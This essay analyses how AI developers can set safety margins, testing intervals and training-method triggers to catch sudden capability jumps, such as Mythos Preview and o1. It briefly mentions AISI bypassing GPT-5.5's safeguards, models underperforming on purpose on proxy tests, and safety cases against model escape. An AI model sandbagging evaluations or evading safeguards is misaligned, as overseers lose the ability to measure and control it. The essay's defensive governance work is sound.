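In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. Anthropic treats Mythos as a separate class from Opus, and Mythos Preview's tokens cost four to five times as much as GPT-5.5's. This is consistent with a larger model, but prices also depend on demand and on how efficiently a company runs its models.

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 provide the best evidence for this explanation. If a new training method had caused the whole gain and Anthropic had applied it to all its models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 should also have risen above the line. They didn't, but Anthropic may have trained them before it was ready to use the method more widely. Opus 5 later matched Mythos 5's score, so if Opus 5 was smaller, size can't have been essential for reaching it. Anthropic may have improved its methods, or trained Opus 5 on material written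 by a Mythos model.

#### Better methods

Anthropic interviewed the people involved to check its view that human researchers had produced the gains. It gave outside reviewers some of the details but has not made them public. This explanation does not rule out that a larger model also contributed. For example, if a researcher found a way to train a larger model more efficiently, both the method and the size would have contributed.

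#### Help from AI

Any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, which the researchers said had contributed little to the main advances. Anthropic also estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the fourfold gain its staff reported with Mythos Preview.

The researchers' account is plausible, but they may have underestimated many small contributions from AI. METR later attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but its estimate was for October, so it doesn't show what caused the gain in April.

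### A jump over time or over compute

Mythos Preview was a jump over time compared with Anthropic's earlier models. It gained over three times as much as expected from the trend, and Epoch AI's index suggests a larger lead in exploiting software weaknesses. The case for a jump in general ability is weak when Mythos Preview is compared with models from the whole industry, since its lead over them could have been zero.

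Whether it was also a jump over compute depends on how much training compute Anthropic used relative to its earlier trend, which it hasn't published. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If that growth produced the old trend of 13.6 points a year, then 5.8 points corresponds to about a 2.6-fold increase in effective compute. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with 2.6 times as much compute as the earlier trend predicted, and its algorithms improved at their usual rate, the model would be on trend for its compute, and the jump over time would result from a larger investment. If Anthropic used only the amount of compute the trend predicted, the same score would also be a jump over compute.

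On the same assumptions, the whole gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is equivalent to a roughly 3.7-fold increase in effective compute. A rule that required a new assessment after every fourfold increase would narrowly have failed to trigger one.

Outsiders can't yet tell from the published evidence whether Anthropic suddenly started getting more from its compute or decided to use much more of it. They would need to know the total compute, how Anthropic divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and whether it had used the new methods on a smaller model first.

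## Choosing intervals and margins when growth is uneven

A developer doesn't need to know what caused Mythos Preview's lead to prepare for another gain of the same size. It can add an allowance for a jump to the rule for smooth growth. If *J* is the largest jump that the developer wants to be able to absorb, the safety margin must satisfy:

*M* ≥ *g* × *T* + *J*

On Anthropic's index, the earlier trend rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above it. With these figures, the rule gives:

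| Interval between tests | Steady growth | Jump | Margin needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six months | 6.8 | 5.8 | 12.6 |
| Three months | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| One month | 1.1 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Continuous testing | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Testing more often reduces only the values in the second column. A developer with a margin of 5 points could wait 4.4 months between tests under the smooth rule, but once it allows for a jump of this size, no interval is short enough. With a margin of 10 points, the longest safe interval falls from almost nine months to less than four.

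Testing more often still shortens the delay in noticing a jump. If a jump is equally likely at any time, the average delay is three months when tests are six months apart and six weeks when they are three months apart. The developer can then respond sooner, though shorter intervals don't reduce how far a jump takes the model past the threshold.

The developer may also be able to reduce *J* by testing saved checkpoints or by training a medium-sized model before a very large one.

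### Jumps and faster trends need different responses

Faster progress calls for shorter intervals between assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025 as a yearly assessment. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an update within the year because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, had already risen from about 5% to 25%.

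At first, it can be hard to tell a single jump from sustained faster growth, a problem that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises about Mythos Preview. If the model's lead was a single jump, a margin of 12.6 points is enough for the next six months. If Anthropic had kept gaining about 8 points every two months, it would have gained about 24 points in six months, nearly twice that margin.

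Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that could reach a capability threshold before the next risk assessment. Under its policy, it may test more often or move these alerts if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises DeepMind for not saying how large the buffer is. It also objects to a testing schedule that depends on noticing jumps, because by then a jump may be too large for the developer to prepare for. That objection seems right for jumps, but adjusting the schedule afterwards works better for a faster trend, which continues after someone has noticed it.

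### A random model of jumps

The formula assumes that the size of the next jump is known. A simple random model does not, though its numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose jumps arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean *μ*, so small jumps are common and large ones rare. The chance that any one jump exceeds the margin is e^(−*M*/*μ*). Jumps of that size therefore arrive at a rate of *λ*e^(−*M*/*μ*) a year, and the chance of at least one within a period *T* is:

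1 − exp(−*λT* e^(−*M*/*μ*))

In this formula, *T* is the whole period of interest, and the interval between tests doesn't appear. With two jumps a year averaging 3 points each and a margin of 6 points, the chance is about 13% in six months and 24% in a year, however often the developer tests.

A wider margin lowers the risk, but it also makes the developer act earlier. The last column below assumes steady growth of 13.6 points a year.

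| Margin | Chance in a year that a jump exceeds it | Months between action and the threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 52% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 24% | 5.3 |
| 9 | 9% | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4% | 10.6 |
| 15 | 1% | 13.2 |

Each additional 3 points takes the same 2.6 months but lowers the yearly risk by less than the last. Going from 6 points to 9 lowers it by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 2 for going from 12 to 15.

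#### What the model leaves out

Steady growth makes the testing interval matter again, because it reduces the margin before a jump arrives. In the example, jumps add an average of 6 points a year, so if total growth is 13.6 points, steady growth adds the other 7.6. Suppose the margin is 10 points and the last test found a model just below the level that prompts action. The chance that a single jump then carries the model past the threshold before the next test is about 7% with a six-month interval and 2.5% with a three-month one.

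Several small jumps can also add up. With the original figures and no steady growth, there is an 18% chance that the jumps in six months total more than 6 points, compared with a 13% chance that a single jump exceeds that. Testing more often helps with this too, because fewer jumps can accumulate between tests.

Jumps may also cluster around new training methods. Suppose the average is still two a year, but all eight jumps expected in a four-year period fall in the year when developers adopt a new method. The chance of exceeding a 6-point margin is then 66% in that year and zero in the other three. A margin based on the average rate would be much too narrow in the year of the new method and too wide in the others.

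Finally, very large jumps may be more common than an exponential distribution implies. Another distribution with the same mean, in which the chance of exceeding *M* is 1/(1 + *M*/6)³, gives almost the same chance of exceeding a 6-point margin but makes jumps above 18 points about six times as common. Years of data on small jumps might not show which distribution is right.

### How uncertain the rate and size are

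Anthropic's models show one clear jump in roughly two years. If jumps arrive at random, that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from about one jump in 80 years to almost three a year. If jump sizes are exponentially distributed, one jump of 5.8 points is compatible with an average jump anywhere from 1.6 points to more than 200. OpenAI's o1 is another example, but it comes from a different company and was measured on a different index, so it can't simply be counted as a second observation of the same process.

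Errors in the scores add to the problem. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 140.9 to 143.7 points for o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next model to set a record. At the ends of these intervals, the newer model could be about a point worse or more than 6 points better. A jump of 3 points, the average in the random model, would be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

Even steady progress happens in steps, because developers release models one at a time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of growth is about 2 points. Small jumps are easy to miss among steps of this size, so anyone who counts only the obvious ones will probably underestimate how often jumps occur and overestimate their average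 size.

For a developer with a wide margin, the average size of jumps matters much more than their frequency. With a margin of 12 points, doubling the frequency raises the yearly risk from about 4% to 7%, while doubling the average size raises it to 24%.

The right allowance also depends on the capability. Dividing the rule by *g* gives the margin in months of ordinary progress. Mythos Preview's lead on Anthropic's general index was worth about five months, so the margin for a six-month interval would be 11 months. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the lead was about seven months, with a range of 3 to 13, so the margin for cyberattacks would be 13 months, or 19 at the top of that range.

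### A model of imperfect tests

The margin formula assumes that an assessment finds every crossing, apart from any allowance for weak elicitation. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) drops this assumption. Its theoretical model places all dangers on a single scale of severity. The tests at each level have a sensitivity, which determines how likely they are to reveal that an AI model has reached that level. Testers use the most severe danger they detect as their estimate of the AI model's ability. The tests have no false positives, so this estimate can be too low but never too high.

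Suppose the tests have the same sensitivity *k* at every level. If the threshold is *y*\* and the AI system has reached *y*, the chance that testers have still missed the crossing is:

exp(−*k* × (*y* − *y*\*))

The further the system goes past the threshold, the more tests it can pass, and the more likely testers are to notice. But their estimate stays too low by about 1/*k* on average, even after many rounds of testing.

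Bova and his co-authors ran examples on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 and danger rising by one level per time step. They compared a strong set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive. The strong set found the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weak one after 1.5. The weak set missed the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time.

They then assumed that testers had few good tests for dangers above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10% for the strong set and 40% for the weak one. The average delay for the weak set fell to 1.27 steps, but only because this average leaves out crossings that nobody detected. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had found past crossings could overrate them for the same reason.

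#### Dividing effort between near and severe dangers

Testers with a limited budget can test mainly for dangers just above the level that models seem to have reached. Bova and colleagues find that this works less well over time. Testers use earlier estimates to choose the level of the next tests, and those estimates were already too low, so the errors build up. If danger begins to rise faster, the new tests may fall well below what the models can do.

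Teams that test only around a distant threshold may be ready for the crossing but see no trend leading up to it, and so have no reason to start building safeguards. They also miss any harm that occurs at lower levels. When the researchers concentrated good tests above level 6 and left only weak ones below, the average delay grew by about one step.

They therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. This is harder for a developer that starts late, because it has to build more tests in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

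Tests of severe dangers are especially useful after a jump. The weak set's results imply a sensitivity of about 0.5 per level. If a system jumps from level 4.5 to 8.5 and these tests are equally sensitive at every level, they have an 83% chance of showing that it has crossed the threshold. If their sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as in the second example, the chance is only 53%, because tests near the old frontier would reveal little about how far the system had gone.

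A developer can't use the model to divide a real budget. The paper describing the model reports that it was difficult to infer the sensitivity of tests by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, from their published evaluations. Real dangers also don't fall on a single scale, and a combination of moderate abilities may be worse than any one alone. The model's assumption of no false positives matters most for choosing a margin, because false alarms are one of the main drawbacks of acting early.

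### DeepMind's conditions for tolerable jumps

No margin covers every possible jump, so a developer has to decide which jumps it could cope with. A useful guide is Shah and colleagues' requirement that a jump not be too large, too frequent or too general.

A jump that stops short of reliable performance gives some warning, but only if the developer has set the threshold for action low enough that early successes trigger it. If the policy requires action only at a 50% pass rate, a rise from 0% to 45% requires no response, and the next ordinary gain can take the model past the threshold.

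The frequency of jumps matters because a developer can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but Shah and colleagues call this expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy. Suppose new safeguards take nine months to build. In the random model, with two jumps a year on average, there is a 78% chance that another jump will arrive before the safeguards are ready. With one jump every two years, the chance is 31%.

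A narrow gain is safer because the model's weakness at other parts of a plan may still prevent serious harm. But a user may supply the missing skills, and sometimes a single skill is enough to cause widespread damage. Breaking a common form of encryption, for example, could expose banks, private messages and software updates. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that American security agencies issued a statement about recent cryptographic advances, and that eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. He considered the situation too unclear to analyse, so it isn't yet evidence of a jump in AI, but it shows that a narrow advance could have wide effects.

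The jumps at o1 and Mythos Preview probably met the first two conditions, at least in general ability. They came about a year and a half apart, and neither took the leading models from uselessness to mastery in every field. It is less clear whether they were narrow enough. Both were largest in particular fields but also raised broad indices, so a developer shouldn't count on weakness in other skills to contain the next jump.

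### The costs of a wide margin

A wide margin makes a developer pay for safeguards before it needs them. If a developer raises its margin from 6.8 points to 12.6, it will act about 11 months before steady growth would reach the threshold, instead of six. If progress then slows to 4 points a year, it could have the safeguards in place for three years before any model crosses the threshold.

Applying safeguards early also burdens some users, because filters meant to stop attackers also block legitimate requests from security staff and biologists. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. It also offers verified organisations the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.2. If safeguards become more accurate in this way, developers can apply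 them earlier with less disruption to legitimate users.

Regulators face a similar trade-off when they set a margin in compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the most cautious choice is a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of what it treated as the frontier, but warns that this threshold might lead to unnecessary regulation.

#### False alarms and moved thresholds

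Measurement error can set off an alarm at any margin. If scores have a standard error of 2 points, a model 2 points below the level for action will appear to have reached it about 16% of the time. A wide margin also causes false alarms when the test is accurate, because a model can reach the level for action while it is still far from dangerous, and no jump may follow. After several of these false alarms, staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

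Bova and colleagues note a barrier to good testing, which is that a team facing a release deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then work to justify that decision. The developer then treats the model as safer than it is, even though the test gave a prompt warning.

The developer can also reinterpret the threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a judgement may be honest. But if the threshold for action is set far below the level of danger, the developer will face many unclear cases, and in each it will have a commercial reason to decide that the threshold meant something higher.

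Outsiders have limited power to prevent this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that developers still make the final decision about releasing their own models. AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly verify the final version. The margin therefore has to include time to check the safeguards as well as build them.

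Writing down in advance what result would prompt action can help protect against moved thresholds. Bova and his co-authors suggest registering new tests before running them, and recording what results to expect if current estimates of danger are accurate and what to expect if they are too low. A company could still change its policy, but the change would be visible.

#### Responding in stages

A developer can make a wide margin less burdensome by requiring only some safeguards at its outer edge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes policies in which safeguards become stricter as a model approaches a threshold, and compares them with the "tiered management" that China's State Council recommends for emergencies.

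With a margin of 12.6 points, for example, reaching the outer edge could require the developer to build and test safeguards and prepare stronger security for the model's weights. The developer could wait to switch on filters that inconvenience users until a model came within 6.8 points of the threshold, the steady growth expected in six months. False alarms at the outer edge would then take up engineering time but have little effect on users.

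A model could jump past both levels before the next test. If the developer had already finished the safeguards, it could switch them on before releasing the model. But it couldn't switch on safeguards that still needed months of work, or undo a theft of the weights during training, so building those safeguards and securing the weights have to begin at the outer edge of the margin.

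## Assessing when the training method changes

Every assessment interval is based on a forecast that models will keep improving much as they did before. A new training method is a reason to doubt that forecast, and it may use too little compute to require an assessment under a compute-based rule. An event trigger is a rule that requires an assessment when something specified changes, such as the training method, regardless of how much compute has been used or how much time has passed since the last assessment.

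### How a trigger works

A developer that adopts a rule to assess its models when the training method changes has to decide what to monitor, who determines whether a change triggers an assessment, which test to run, and what must wait for the result.

A developer can start by checking its own training plans, because it knows how it intends to train a model before it knows what the model will be able to do. Before each large run, the training team could record the base model, compute, reward method, data, tools and longest answer allowed. Assessors would then compare this record with the one for the last model they fully assessed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, research and assessment teams often work together to identify runs that may bring a large gain. They consider whether the model is a major launch, how much compute it needs, whether it handles new kinds of input, and whether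 it uses "compute multipliers", meaning better architectures or algorithms. Some developers exempt runs below a certain amount of compute, unless the model is specialised, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences.

The people who want a run to go ahead shouldn't decide alone whether it counts as a change in training method. Most leading developers keep their assessment teams separate from their development teams, and some add reviewers who challenge the assessors' methods and conclusions. Doubtful cases should count as changes. The Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers assess a model if its training plans might still change.

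Assessors can start with automated comparisons with earlier models, which take days. If these show an unusual gain, assessors can test for the particular skills that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm. That takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. If a developer makes six notable changes a year, running a two-week test after each takes 84 days. Starting with a two-day check each time takes 40 days in total if only two of the changes then need the longer test. The quick check has to suit the new training method. Assessors will underestimate a reasoning model if they allow it only the short answers that suited its predecessor.

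The danger determines which work has to wait for testing. People with few resources usually need wide access to a model before they can do much harm with it, so developers can test for this kind of misuse closer to release. They have to test earlier for dangers that can arise inside the company, such as theft of the weights. A pause doesn't have to stop all research. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

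### Which events should count

For a new model, five events are good candidates:

- A new kind of reinforcement learning may have its own growth curve and ceiling, so results from the old method are a poor guide. The same applies when a developer starts rewarding success at a new type of task, such as attacks on practice networks.
- A new pre-training run or a larger size tier may produce rare skills that earlier models lacked. Even a repeat of an old run can turn out differently by chance.
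- A large rise in the compute allowed per answer can greatly improve results without any change to the weights, as it did for o1 in mathematics.
- New tools can supply what a model lacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. Users can also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.
- An unexpected result on a cheap proxy test can reveal a gain that nobody connected with any change in training.

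A developer can't rely on assessing each base model once, because one pre-training run can be followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to use the same base for further reinforcement learning.

#### Setting the proxy alarm

A proxy has to use little enough compute to run throughout training. The Forum suggests benchmarks that the model won't saturate, or perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. An unexpectedly low score deserves attention too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

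Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that all developers use perplexity to set shared limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he put the logarithm of perplexity (the loss) at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. But Pachocki acknowledged that written-out reasoning improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. An alarm based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed o1, so developers would also need benchmarks.

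Using more proxies also produces more false alarms. Suppose scores are normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the alarm threshold is 4 points above the forecast. A single test would give a false alarm for about 2% of models, but with ten independent tests, 21% of models would set off at least one. Raising the threshold to 6 points reduces that to about 1%, but would have missed Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend.

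### What the current documents require

Most rules in force depend on a release or a gain in ability. Few depend directly on how the developer trained the model.

The European Union's code of practice comes close to a general trigger rule. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Providers should conduct "lighter-touch model evaluations at trigger points", according to a summary by the law firm Kennedys, and Gilbert + Tobin say the full assessment comes before the model goes on the market. Providers must also reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and whenever they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined it or will. A training method that makes the old tests misleading could provide such grounds, though this clause concerns the framework, not a particular model.

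According to the law firm RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, the EU's guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek added about 18% to V3's training compute to make R1. If another company had done the same to V3, it would have stayed below the EU's threshold despite the large gain in ability.

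OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties assessments mainly to deployments, but its "Critical" level, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI therefore needs to know during training whether a model has reached that level. Its separate, narrower Frontier Governance Framework, for compliance with California and EU law, applies to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones.

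OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company is "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage", from research to use by staff and then to public release. A new training method would therefore come under review, at the latest, when staff wanted to use the resulting model for practical work.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy instead use signs of greater ability to trigger a new analysis. These clauses should cover a new training method if it works, but the developer can't tell whether it has worked without first testing the model. A preliminary test that takes few resources solves this problem, and METR's template for smaller developers starts with one. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance lists changes in training as reasons to look more closely, but it describes common practice and isn't binding.

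### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), under which developers would have to provide structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

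The proposal gives several people the power to stop a run. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each has a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

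*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case, one of which is the scope within which its argument holds. If a developer includes the reward method, tools and answer length in the scope, a change to any of them takes the model outside it, and the developer has to make the argument again.

The proposal covers every frontier reinforcement learning run, so nobody has to decide whether a method is new. But it covers pre-training, and tools that a developer adds later, in less detail. As 卜 describes them, the guidelines also focus on preventing misbehaviour through training, containment and monitoring. A developer could have a convincing case that a model won't escape and still not know how much the model could help someone build a weapon, so the case would need to include dangerous-capability tests.

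Mowshowitz thinks the proposal might not be enough, but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. In its November post, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

### GPT-4o to o1 under different rules

OpenAI gave no compute totals when it announced o1, so we apply a compute rule under different assumptions. The table shows when each rule would have required a test between GPT-4o and o1-preview, the first public version of o1.

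| Rule | Test required? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold training compute, if the base models were similar in size | No | – |
| Fourfold training compute, if o1-preview had a new base with four times the compute | Yes | During pre-training |
| Fourfold effective compute | Probably | Once tests had shown the gain |
| Six months since GPT-4o's published rating | Yes | 8 February 2025 |
| Change of training method | Yes | Before reinforcement learning for reasoning began |

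The first row assumes that reinforcement learning took at most 1% as much compute as pre-training, as the estimates for o3 suggest. OpenAI would have had to repeat the reinforcement learning 300 times to reach a fourfold increase in compute. In the second row, the compute rule does require a test, but the test comes too early to measure what the reasoning training added.

o1-preview scored 6.7 ECI points above GPT-4o. Using the same conversion as for DeepSeek's R1, that gap corresponds to about 7 to 29 times the effective compute. Both ends of that range are well above four, but OpenAI could have calculated them only after testing the model. The calendar limit would have come almost five months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

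The method-change rule would have required the earliest relevant test, but OpenAI hasn't published when the training began, so nobody outside the company can say when that test would have taken place. The rule would also have needed careful wording, because OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and someone could have argued that the method wasn't new. A clause that named rewards for correct answers after long reasoning would have prevented that argument, but its author would have had to anticipate the method.

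OpenAI gave o1-preview its "medium" rating before release, in time to inform the decision on public access. An assessment triggered by the change in training method would have helped mainly by giving earlier notice to those responsible for security and internal use. At a "medium" rating, a late discovery would probably have done little harm, but the same delay could matter much more with a model that reached "High" or "Critical".

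#### After the first test of a new method

The full version of o1 gained another 6.9 points on the ECI by December. If OpenAI had trained for longer with the same method, a rule requiring only one test per method would have missed this half of the gain.

A developer can count the compute spent on the new method separately when deciding when to test. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, so a rule requiring a test at every fourfold increase in that compute would have led to at least one test between them. Even a fourfold increase may be too large a gap between tests. On the typical curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, a fourfold increase around the midpoint brings 60% of the total gain, while a twofold increase brings at most a third. Testing at every doubling until the curve flattens would be sensible.

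### Where triggers fail

Developers often change their training methods, and most changes are small. Forty adjustments a year that add 0.2 points each would add 8 points in total, more than Mythos Preview's lead, though none would look important on its own. Assessors can avoid part of this problem by comparing each version with the last one they fully assessed instead of the one just before it, but they would still need to notice that the small gains were adding up.

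Developers also judge their own changes. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and criticised the company for sprinting "from one launch to the next", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. A team in a hurry has a reason to call a new method a refinement of an old one, though Robinson's criticism doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI misclassified a change. Vetoes and dissenting reports make misclassification harder, but the people who write and review them still work for the company.

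Fixing the criteria in advance helps too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU code makes providers define their risk tiers beforehand, so providers can't loosen the tiers when they want to release a model. A regulator could similarly ask providers to list in advance the events that would trigger a new assessment.

Outsiders would still find it hard to check whether an event had occurred, because they can see a release or a calendar date but not a new reward method. The companies can't see one another's methods either. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It published its perplexity results partly to create a shared measure, but the tests used its own private code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει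 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that nobody else can verify the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. If the body could inspect training records in confidence, it could check how each company applied its triggers without revealing the methods to competitors.

The most serious weakness is that capabilities may jump without any change that people recognise as important. Opus 5's unplanned gain in exploiting software weaknesses may be an example. Developers may also face more new methods than they can assess. Pachocki expects that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports his concern that progress could then outpace work on monitoring and safety.

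### Adding a calendar limit

Fixed intervals and triggers fail in different circumstances, so a developer can use one to cover for the other.

| Rule | Finds early | Finds late or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute interval | Gains from larger training runs | Gains from new methods, tools or longer answers |
| Fixed calendar interval | Gains just before a test is due | Gains just after a test |
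| Event triggers | Gains from changes that people recognise | Unrecognised changes and small gains that add up |
| Triggers with a calendar limit | Gains from changes that people recognise | Other gains, until the next scheduled test |

Suppose triggered assessments find 80% of jumps within half a month, and a six-month limit between assessments catches the rest after three months on average. The average delay is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, or one month, compared with three months for the calendar limit alone. If the developer recognises only half of the important changes, the average delay rises to 1.75 months. With triggers alone, it might never find the jumps that came from changes it missed. These figures assume that each test works, so weak elicitation would lengthen every delay.

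The developer can use the combination to anticipate when a jump might happen, though it doesn't make the jump smaller. In the earlier example of jumps clustered in the year of a new method, the chance that one exceeded a 6-point margin was 66%. Widening the margin to 12 points for that year alone would reduce the chance to about 14%. Before training starts, the developer could also install safeguards strong enough for the whole range of likely results, then test in detail while giving a few people access. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may choose this approach.

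A practical rule would require an assessment at whichever of these came first: a listed event, a doubling of the compute spent on a new method, a fourfold increase in total effective compute, or six months. Only a full assessment should restart the six-month period. Otherwise, a developer that made frequent small changes could keep restarting it with quick checks and never run a full assessment.
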